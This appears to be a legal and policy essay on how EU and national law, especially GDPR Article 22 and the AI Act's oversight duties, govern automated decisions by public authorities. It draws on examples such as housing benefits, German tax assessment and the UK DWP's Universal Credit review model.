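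Selecting people for inspection is easier to justify if nothing else happens to them automatically. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may select cases by risk without a specific law if a person is then meaningfully involved in assessing those selected. The body must investigate and address the risk of discrimination before it starts selecting, and reassess that risk periodically. The advice would cover a system that lists files for an inspector to open, but it does not support one that freezes payments for everyone on the list.

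### What national laws allow

Article 22 lets each EU country decide which automated decisions to authorise. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has set the general rule since 2017. An authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an authority's room to judge whether a vague term, such as "suitable", fits a case. The Act also requires authorities to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss.

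German law also regulates automated decisions outside Section 35a. The code on social procedure allows fully automated decisions unless the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it, and tax law has a similar rule. Whether these provisions allow automation depends more on how authorities recognise an unusual case than on whether the statute leaves them a choice.

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. For example, an official could establish that an applicant cares for a disabled relative, and software could then calculate and grant the allowance. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance. This leaves little room for machine-learning models,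 which learn from data instead of following rules written by people. The person must also be able to ask the authority for a review, with exceptions mainly for decisions that give applicants everything they asked for.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that widened the use of automated administrative decisions, but held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The authority must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in her case. A model whose behaviour nobody at the authority can explain fails this condition even if the model never changes. According to Kastanas and Pavlidis, French authorities must also tell people how and to what extent an algorithm contributed to a decision, even if it only assisted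 an official.

The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, has moved furthest from Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Since 5 February 2026, the law has required that people subject to these decisions receive information about them and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

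A housing office that automatically refused every applicant who scored below 20 would face different legal constraints in each system. Under section 35a the office would have to find a provision that permits the automation and show that eligibility leaves no room for judgement. In Finland the problem would be the use of a learned score. The French test allows a model that stays fixed until staff approve a new version, but the office would have to explain each refusal in detail. In the UK the office could probably go ahead if it offered the safeguards and did not rely on sensitive data.

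### The UK duty to inquire

The British safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if AI strongly influences it. Huq argues that an older rule of public law, from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, can cover these decisions. In that case, an education minister ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace selective schools. He doubted that the council could organise the selection of pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to co-operate.

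Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he had not established whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq would apply the same duty to an official who relies on an AI recommendation, and extend it from the facts of the case to the suitability and reliability of the system. The housing office has to decide whether the applicant meets the conditions in the statute, and a low score does not establish whether she does. The office would also need to know how well the model works for people like her. If she is self-employed and the office knows only that the model is 95% accurate overall, it lacks the most important figure, which is the model's accuracy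 for self-employed applicants.

English courts enforce the duty cautiously. They leave the choice of what to investigate mainly to the authority, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. They have also held that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard of review is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq considers it sufficient, because once an authority relies substantially on an AI system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

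Huq's argument extends the existing case law, and under such a lenient standard an office with a mediocre test report might still win in court. The duty would be most useful against an authority that bought a system and never asked how often it was wrong. It also sensibly makes the authority responsible for testing, since the authority can test a model before giving a caseworker the scores, and she cannot do so between appointments.

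### Should rule-bound decisions need a reviewer?

When the facts are certain and the rule leaves no choice, a reviewer can only confirm the correct result or introduce a mistake. Suppose a city renews 60,000 permits a year and an official spends three minutes on each. That takes 3,000 hours, close to two full-time jobs, and nearly every check confirms the result already obtained from the register. In the same time, officials could speak for an hour with each of 3,000 people disputing a refusal.

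Full automation also lets the office be candid with applicants. If nobody has looked at a case, the office can say so in its letter and offer a real review, whereas a signature on an unread file may lead the applicant to believe that someone has already considered her arguments. With full automation, the office can also concentrate its testing on the rules.

One argument against automating even seemingly mechanical decisions is that establishing the facts can require judgment. To apply a test such as "income below €2,000 a month", somebody has to decide whether wages that a bankrupt employer never paid count as income. Australia's Robodebt scheme showed that even a simple comparison of income figures can cause harm. Kastanas and Pavlidis describe a related failure in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where minor discrepancies or risk indicators triggered severe sanctions without adequate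 individual assessment.

A right to human review after a decision helps only those who use it. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch regulator, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. People who struggle with official letters are probably less likely to appeal, and many of them depend on benefits. An office that saves three minutes by not checking a refusal may shift hours of work to an applicant who has less time and knowledge than its staff.

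On balance, the case for automation is convincing when an authority grants what someone asked for on the basis of reliable register data. It is much weaker for refusals, suspensions and repayment demands, where someone can lose her home before anyone corrects a mistake. An authority with a suitable legal basis could therefore automate clear approvals and have officials assess everything else.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

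In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an organisation may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

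That clarification matters most to companies that rely on the contract exception, which requires them to show that automation is necessary. A benefits office would still need a law that authorises its automated decisions. But the change of structure could weaken the principle from SCHUFA that such decisions are prohibited unless an exception applies, because the CJEU derived that principle from the present wording.

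Member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, have resisted parts of the proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) dates from 20 February. In March the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a draft compromise from the Council that, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary more favourable to the Commission's plans, also predicted in June that the Council would deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed.

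The proposal then stalled. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the member states' ambassadors were due to approve a negotiating text, but it disappeared from their agenda. The work passed to the Irish Council presidency, which began in July 2026. Two European Parliament committees have adopted a draft report, and the newspaper expects complex negotiations between the institutions. Until they agree, an authority has to plan under the existing Article 22.

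### A permit, a benefit and a referral

A resident's parking permit has a legal effect because it lets someone park where others may not. If the rules require only an address in the zone and a car in the applicant's name, the city can check each fact in a register, and no discretion is involved. The city can then automate the permit if a law authorises this and contains the necessary safeguards. It should send apparent refusals to an official, since the address register may not yet show that someone moved last week. An official should also handle requests for exceptions, such as one from a daughter who visits her sick father every day, because the rules leave room for choice.

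A **disability benefit** is much less suitable for automation. The decision rests on health data, so the authority can automate it only under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It also requires judging how far a condition limits someone's daily life. Kastanas and Pavlidis warn that automatic rejection under rigid thresholds would curtail the right to be heard if applicants could not add medical or social context. An official should therefore assess the claim. Software could still calculate the amount afterwards, or renew the benefit for someone whose condition an official has already recognised as permanent, provided the law covers this use of health data.

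When a teacher makes a **child-protection referral**, a system scores it, and the score influences whether a social worker visits the family. An investigation can significantly affect parents and children. If the office investigates nearly every high score and closes nearly every low one, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the score is the decision, even though it may not look like one. Recital 71 also counsels against automated decisions about children, and the choice to investigate depends heavily on context. A social worker should read every report, including those with low scores. If software closes a report and the child is in danger, the family will not appeal, and the office may learn of its mistake only when someone reports the child again.

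## What the AI Act requires before a high-risk system is switched on

An office whose officials really assess every case avoids the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, but the AI Act may still apply in full. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, summarising the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. That depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The provider is the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses it.

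The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so a new system like the housing model does not have to meet them until 2 December 2027.

### Finding out whether a system is high-risk

The office should first check that its software counts as AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This covers learned models, but recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although data protection and administrative law would still apply.

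Next comes Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator, counts eight areas. These entries matter most to public authorities:

- **Benefits and services:** evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming it.
- **Law enforcement:** for example, assessing the reliability of evidence or someone's risk of reoffending.
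- **Migration, asylum and border control:** for example, helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.
- **Justice:** helping courts research and interpret facts and law.
- **Education and employment:** for example, deciding on school admissions or filtering applications for a job at the authority itself.
- **Biometrics:** for example, identifying people at a distance by their faces.

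Recital 58 mentions housing assistance, so the housing model falls under the first entry. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page extends that entry to systems that determine whether current recipients are legitimately entitled to a benefit. A system that picks recipients for a fraud inspection therefore probably counts, even though it does not stop any payments. The Commission excludes some uses from the entry, including a system that only recommends which official should handle an application.

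A resident's parking permit is not essential assistance, so software that grants one is not high-risk under this entry. A system that scores child-protection reports is harder to classify, because the family under suspicion has not applied for anything. An authority would be wise to treat it as high-risk anyway, given what is at stake.

### The exemptions and the rule on profiling

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must meet one of four conditions, which a benefits office might encounter as follows:

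- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting scanned letters into payslips, leases and everything else.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as putting an official's draft letter into plainer language.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing an assessment that a person has completed unless someone properly reviews the matter.
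- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating a foreign lease.

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. The housing model estimates from payslips and household data whether an applicant qualifies, so it is high-risk even if the supplier calls the score "preparatory". The supplier also cannot avoid this classification by splitting the model into several harmless-looking parts. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines assess such parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

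A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, register the system and show the document to the regulator on request. An office considering the system should ask for the document before signing a contract, because if the provider is wrong, the office will be using a high-risk system without any of the required safeguards.

The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for explaining these rules. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The examples may therefore still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

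### When an authority becomes the provider

The provider must do most of the work before launch. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the provider's duties as risk management, detailed technical documentation, an assessment that the system meets the requirements, a CE mark and registration in an EU database. The deployer must manage the risks of using the system.

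An authority that commissions a model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. An authority can also become a provider unintentionally. For example, a housing office might give its staff a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters, and a team leader might start asking it which applicants qualify for support. According to Data Protection Report, using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can make an organisation the provider. The office would then have no technical documentation for the new use, and no supplier would have designed oversight measures for it. Clearly banning staff from using the chatbot to assess eligibility is much easier than meeting a provider's obligations.

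### What Article 14 requires of the system

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the oversight article from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the last days of the month, for example, officials in a benefits office might well accept scores without opening the files. A supplier can foresee this, so it should design the system to account for it.

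Article 14(3) requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider may therefore be able to leave much of the work to the office's staff. The office should find out how much before it buys the system, because measures left to staff take up their time every day.

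The fourth paragraph lists five things the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The table applies them to the hypothetical housing office.

| Ability | What the supplier could build in or supply | What an official or manager then does |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies | Error rates for separate groups, and a weekly chart of low scores | Knowing that the model misjudges many self-employed applicants, she works through their invoices herself. |
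| Stay aware of automation bias | A notice that she has accepted the last 200 scores in a row | She reopens ten of those files and asks a colleague for a second opinion. |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note on what the score measures and which data lowered it | She reads a score of 17 as an estimate from past cases, which does not establish that the applicant earns too much. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to decide a file without a score and to undo a decision after it has gone out | She sets aside the score of an applicant whose bankrupt employer never paid the wages on her payslips. |
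| Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop function that preserves half-finished applications | After a faulty update the duty manager stops the scoring, and officials continue from the saved files. |

The provider has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves every row open to dispute. The duty on automation bias is especially modest because it requires only that people be able to remain aware of the tendency. A provider might claim that a warning in the manual achieves this. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong scores officials may accept.

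### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph contains a much firmer rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. The rule does not cover verification, which is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking a photo an applicant takes of herself against her identity card.

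Suppose a camera at a town hall matches a visitor to a list of people the town has banned from the building. The guard may not turn him away on that basis until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the match.

The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches get through. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm about 4%. If the second person always follows the first, the figure stays at 20% and the town has paid for a second check that adds nothing. In practice, two people often find the same faces difficult, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 20%.

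The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force cannot make this exception itself, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. But the exception could remove the second check in fields where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### The people the deployer must assign

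Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

In the housing office, a competent reviewer understands the rules on irregular income and what a score means. Her training should cover this particular system, including the cases it tends to get wrong. She has authority if she can approve an applicant whom the model scored at 17 without first asking her manager. Support is the vaguest of the four conditions, but it should at least include access to the documents, someone to ask about difficult cases, and enough time.

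The Act does not set a daily limit on files per reviewer, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An office could therefore pass a superficial inspection with training certificates and a job description. To find out whether reviewers have the necessary support, an inspector would also have to ask for their daily caseload.

A more general duty on staff training has become weaker. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support its development. The European Parliament and Council justified this change mainly by the burden on smaller organisations, but it also applies to large public authorities, which makes the specific requirement for reviewers more important.

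### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page names bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services, so a city cannot avoid the assessment by having a contractor run its housing support. The duty covers Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure.

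The assessment must describe how the authority will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them. It must also describe the oversight measures and what the authority will do if the harm occurs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the plan for responding to harm includes internal governance and complaint mechanisms. An authority may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but must update any information that has changed.

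For the housing office, the entry on oversight might read:

> The system scores every application. An official assesses each application that scores 80 or less before the office sends a letter. Software approves the others, as the housing statute permits, and a team leader reopens 50 of these approvals every week, chosen at random. Each official handles at most 20 files a day and sees the payslips, the lease and the applicant's statement. Officials can depart from the score without a manager's approval. Because the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, a second official assesses every refusal in that group. The duty manager can suspend scoring at any time, and officials then work without it.

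As with the better answers to ALTAI's questions, an inspector could check nearly every sentence of this entry against the office's records.

The authority must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, of the results, but it does not need the regulator's approval before it starts using the system. The assessment therefore works mainly by making the office think through its arrangements and commit to them in writing. It will prevent a badly overseen system only if someone in the office takes an unfavourable result seriously or the regulator reads the notification and acts.

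The Commission is preparing a compulsory template. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the draft is open for feedback until 15 January 2027. Authorities that already have to assess data protection risks can save some work, because the amended *Article 27* lets them refer to or include relevant sections of that assessment.

### Registration

Under Article 49, a public authority must register itself and its use of an Annex III system in an EU database before it starts using the system, again with an exception for critical infrastructure. Under Article 26(8), it may not use a system that the provider should have registered but did not. The authority's entry includes a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment. A refused applicant or a journalist could look up whether the housing office uses a scoring model and what risks the office identified.

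Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public cannot see. An asylum seeker therefore cannot use the database to find out whether a system helped to assess her application.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The table gives the revised timetable from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and adds the transition rules for existing systems.

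| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including oversight, impact assessments and registration |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030, or 31 December 2030 on another reading | Duties for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |
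| 31 December 2030 | Duties for AI in large EU databases that was in service before 2 August 2027 |

The uncertain date matters to any authority that already uses a scoring model. The Act generally covers older high-risk systems only once their design changes significantly. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply even without such a change. An annotated copy of *Article 111* that predates the Omnibus gives their deadline as 2 August 2030, while a European Commission question-and-answer page gives 31 December 2030, so authorities should plan for the earlier date.

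Both sources define an older system as one in service before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk duties were originally due to start. An authority that launches a system between that date and December 2027 should check the cut-off in the amended article before counting on extra time. A significant redesign would end the transition early, so an office that replaces its model in 2028 cannot wait until 2030.

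The large EU databases include the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to search for people and objects, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. If AI in one of these databases wrongly flags someone, the Act's oversight duties may not help them until the end of 2030.

### What applies in the meantime

Until December 2027, an authority can lawfully introduce a new scoring model without meeting Article 14, but other rules already restrict its use. The Act's bans cover, for example, certain forms of social scoring and the use of profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. A chatbot that answers applicants' questions must identify itself as a machine unless this is obvious. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Commission adopted its final guidelines on these transparency duties on 20 July. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions, national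 administrative law and the prohibition of discrimination still apply.

The Omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council specifically mention eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences. A housing office could use such data to check whether its model wrongly gives low scores to one ethnic group more often than to others, well before the office's other duties begin.

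An office that signs a five-year contract in 2027 should require the five abilities in Article 14 from the start, even if the Act's requirements are delayed. Once the office has bought the system, the supplier has little incentive to redesign its screens for free.

### The missing standard and the Spanish guide

The European standardisation bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for how providers can meet the Act's requirements. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. It was still in development in October 2026, so a supplier cannot yet truthfully claim that its system meets a harmonised EU standard on human oversight. According to European Parliament Research,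 only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, on quality management.

Spain's AI supervisor has published practical advice while the standard is missing (AESIA, 2025). The guide is not binding, and the agency plans to update it in light of the Omnibus. One of the guide's two running examples is a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive.

Its most concrete addition is a "forced error" mode, a function built in by the provider that deliberately produces wrong outputs. The deployer uses it in tests before launch and in staff training. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to recognise the mistake and enter the right range. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could harm a real applicant. The exercise gives an office evidence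 of whether its reviewers notice errors, which Article 14 does not explicitly require it to have.

AESIA also wants the system to record both its proposal and the person's final decision. It wants families to be told why they received a certain amount or nothing, and what would have had to be different for them to qualify. These explanations restore part of the human agency that the Act's article on oversight leaves out.

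The guide is less convincing on large caseloads. It says people often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many, but it generally recommends that someone validate each action of a high-risk system even when the volume is high. Like ALTAI, it does not address how long a validation should take or how many an official can do in a day.

### Must someone oversee each decision?

The Act's text suggests there is no general duty to review each decision. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, and allows the measures to vary with the risk. One of the five abilities is to reverse an output, which implies that some outputs may take effect before anyone intervenes. When legislators wanted people to check each case before anyone acts, as with biometric matches, they said so explicitly. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems also include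 automated decisions on eligibility, which would make little sense if the Act required a person to assess every case first.

The opposing argument is that oversight is meant to minimise risk. If a wrong refusal leads to a family losing its home, a manager who watches weekly totals may notice the problem only after the eviction, too late to protect that family. AESIA similarly advises against purely retrospective oversight for high-risk uses, because the harm to people's rights may be difficult to undo.

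This argument is persuasive for refusals and other harmful decisions but much weaker for approvals, so it does not establish a duty to review every decision individually. The better reading is that the deployer must always assign someone to oversee the system, while the need for individual review depends on what a wrong decision would do and whether the office could reverse it in time. An office would not meet this requirement if it had a stop button but made nobody responsible for pressing it, but it could meet it with automatic approvals if it regularly checked a sample of them.

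Individual review can still be compulsory for other reasons. The GDPR or national law may require a person to decide, and often will for refusals. The supplier's instructions may also require an official to approve every refusal, and Article 26 obliges deployers to take measures to use a high-risk system in line with its instructions. An office that plans to review only a sample should therefore read the instructions before deciding how many officials it needs.

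## Choosing where people stand in the process

Unless the law or the supplier's instructions require a person to decide, the housing office can choose how its officials and its model share the work. There are five basic arrangements, and the office can use different ones for approvals, refusals and inspections.

### Five ways to share the work

In the most demanding arrangement, the official reads the file and records a provisional decision before the software shows her the score. The decision goes out if it agrees with the score; otherwise, a colleague examines the file. The score cannot influence her first view, and the disagreements show the office where to look for errors by the model or the staff. But the model saves hardly any time, and a mistake gets through whenever the official and the model both make it, for instance when both count wages that a bankrupt employer never paid. Busy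 officials may also enter "eligible" in every file just to reveal the score.

Her independence may also fade over time. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could still form the same judgement without the machine. They describe an intensive-care doctor whose long work with a warning system has changed her idea of which patients are in danger, so that the system influences her judgement even when she overrules it. An official who has seen thousands of low scores for self-employed applicants might likewise come to distrust invoices before any score appears. The office could check for this by occasionally giving the same files to someone who has never worked with the model.

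If the official instead approves each output, she sees the score and the file together, and nothing goes out until she confirms. This is easy to introduce because it resembles the way offices already sign letters, and a careful official can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone. The main weakness is automation bias, because reviewing an output can shrink to a single click. Even a careful official also misses patterns across many files.

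The office can also let the model grant support and leave refusals to officials, as in the White Paper's social security example. Eligible applicants with high scores get their money quickly, and officials spend their time on cases where a mistake could leave someone homeless. However, officials do not review approvals, so they miss wrongful ones and awards that are too low. If the model grants €180 a month to someone entitled to €240, it has refused her €60 a month, but the office records an approval and no official sees the file. The office should therefore treat any award below what the applicant claimed as a refusal.

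If the official receives only files that the model did not approve, she also knows before opening them that they scored low, even if the office hides the scores. Adding some unmarked high-scoring files to her pile would make that inference less reliable.

Where a law permits automated refusals, the model can approve or refuse routine cases and pass only uncertain ones to an official. This saves more staff time, but it works only if the cases the model would get wrong are among those passed to an official. A model trained on few self-employed applicants might give an eligible plumber a score of 8, low enough for an automatic refusal, and no official would see his application.

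Finally, people can stay on the loop, supervising the system as a whole while it decides individual cases. An analyst who compares results and examines a sample will probably miss a single applicant with unusual circumstances. By the time she sees a pattern, the system has usually already harmed some people. The office can prevent some of this harm by holding each week's letters until she has checked the totals.

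| Arrangement | Effort per case | When a person can intervene | Errors that tend to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official decides before seeing the output | Full assessment, plus a second look at disagreements | Before the decision takes effect | Mistakes that the official and the model share |
| Official approves each output | Anything from seconds to a full assessment | Before the decision takes effect | Plausible wrong scores, and patterns across files |
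| Machine grants, only a person refuses | None for automatic approvals, full assessment for the rest | Before a refusal, but only after an approval | Wrongful approvals and awards that are too low |
| Machine decides routine cases and passes on uncertain ones | None for routine cases, full assessment for uncertain ones | Before the decision in uncertain cases only | Confident mistakes in either direction |
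| People supervise the whole and can stop it | None for most cases, but a steady cost for monitoring | Usually after the first decisions have taken effect | Single unusual cases, and early victims of a pattern |

For housing support, a sensible combination would be automatic approvals, officials who assess every possible refusal, and an analyst who monitors both. For the groups on which the model performs worst, officials could record their own view before seeing the score. Restricting this step to those groups would limit the extra work.

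### How Germany routes tax returns

Since 2017, section 155(4) of the German Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess returns entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle them. Software compares each return with data from employers and insurers, and a risk filter looks for entries that need checking. If it finds none, the software calculates the tax and issues the assessment. If it finds any, an official examines those entries.

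Taxpayers can also bring in an official by explaining unusual circumstances in a text field provided for this. Benefits offices could usefully do the same. An applicant who knows that her payslips are misleading could then reach a person whether or not a model flagged her case for review.

Section 88(5) sets minimum conditions for the filter. Officials must examine whatever it flags and be able to choose other cases for a full examination. The system must also select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full, and the authorities must regularly check whether the filter achieves its purpose.

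Without the random cases, officials might correct a third of the flagged returns and conclude that the filter works well, even if it missed thousands of other errors. The law does not specify how many random cases are sufficient. It also forbids publishing details of the filter where this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so taxpayers may be unable to judge whether the sample is large enough.

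The share of returns that the software assesses without an official is a poor measure of quality, because a tax office can quickly raise it by loosening the filter. Benefits offices also face different risks. A taxpayer can often wait a few months for a refund, but a tenant who relies on benefits to pay her rent cannot. A filter designed mainly to protect public money will also be better at detecting people who claim too much than people who receive too little, so a benefits office would have to design its filter to find both.

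### The British trial of a model that selects people for review

When an authority selects people for review, the burden on them may begin before staff decide the outcome. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check whether a claim is correct, and claimants typically have to send documents such as bank statements. The department says its staff will always make the decisions on the selected cases. It also says some of the model's criteria must remain confidential, so claimants may not find out why their claims were selected.

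The trial changes the department's approach. In December 2024, a minister said that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select cases for these reviews, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024).

Before the trial, most reviews turned out to be unnecessary because the claim was correct. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records 1,149,940 reviews from the scheme's start in 2022 to March 2025. Staff found something wrong with 243,600 claims (21%), including some on which the department had paid too little, and nothing wrong with the other 906,000 or so. As the scheme grew from about 24,000 reviews in its first financial year to 924,000 in its third, the share of incorrect claims fell from 32% to 20%.

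The department estimates that the reviews saved £1,168 million over the three years, about half of it in future payments it expected to avoid. This estimate does not account for harm to claimants. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 people who had gone through a review and raises significant questions about how the process can remain fair. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant says that the department repeatedly reviewed her claim despite knowing about her history of suicidal thoughts. One account cannot show how common such harm is, but it suggests that a review can harm claimants whatever staff decide at the end.

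A good model could reduce this burden. If 30% of the reviews in the third year had found an error instead of 20%, about 92,000 fewer would have involved a correct claim. But a model with a higher success rate could still select people unfairly. IBTimes UK reports that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department should therefore compare the model's choices with a random sample. It should also publish how often the model selects people from each group and how often their claims turn out to be correct.

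In October 2026 an MP asked for similar figures on claims that AI had referred for investigation. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply gives no figures by group. It may be consistent with the trial, since a review of a claim's accuracy is not formally a fraud investigation, though a claimant who has to find her bank statements may not notice the difference. However, the reply also lists Targeted Case Reviews among the department's activities against fraud and error.

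The department already had a model that flags risky requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit that claimants later repay. In July 2025 this was its only machine-learning model in live service at scale, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). DWP told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. To judge the burden on claimants, the committee would also need to know how many flagged requests staff reviewed and then approved.

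### Does approving every case count as oversight?

DWP staff are in the loop for payment decisions, because the department does not change a payment without them. But if the model's top-ranked claims go to review by default, staff are at most on the loop for selecting claims for review. For Baum and Laux, a person's role depends on the process being described. An authority that claims to have a human in the loop should therefore specify which decision it means.

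Baum and Laux place the overseer outside the chain that produces a decision, so in their view a required approval is not in itself oversight, though the same person can both approve decisions and oversee the system. They count someone who watches attentively and rightly leaves the system alone as overseeing it, because she would have stopped a bad decision. They conclude that a well-prepared monitor can protect people better than an official who approves every case without real scrutiny.

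Suppose, for example, that the hypothetical housing model's 400 errors about self-employed applicants are all wrongful refusals, spread evenly over a year. An official who must review every refusal and catches one error in ten prevents 40 of them. An analyst who reviews no individual files notices the pattern after two months and has officials assess self-employed applicants without the model from then on. If the officials judge every case correctly, her decision prevents about 333 wrongful refusals over the remaining ten months.

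This comparison favours the analyst because it pairs her with a poor reviewer. An official who caught nine errors in ten would prevent 360 wrongful refusals, including most of those in the first two months. Monitoring is also hard to do well. Citing Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", Baum and Laux acknowledge that it takes sustained attention from someone who no longer practises the task herself.

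The argument goes too far as a reading of the AI Act. The Act's article on oversight requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, which makes both of them necessary to the decision. The same article requires that overseers be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", which an official who handles individual cases can do. Baum and Laux say that they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms.

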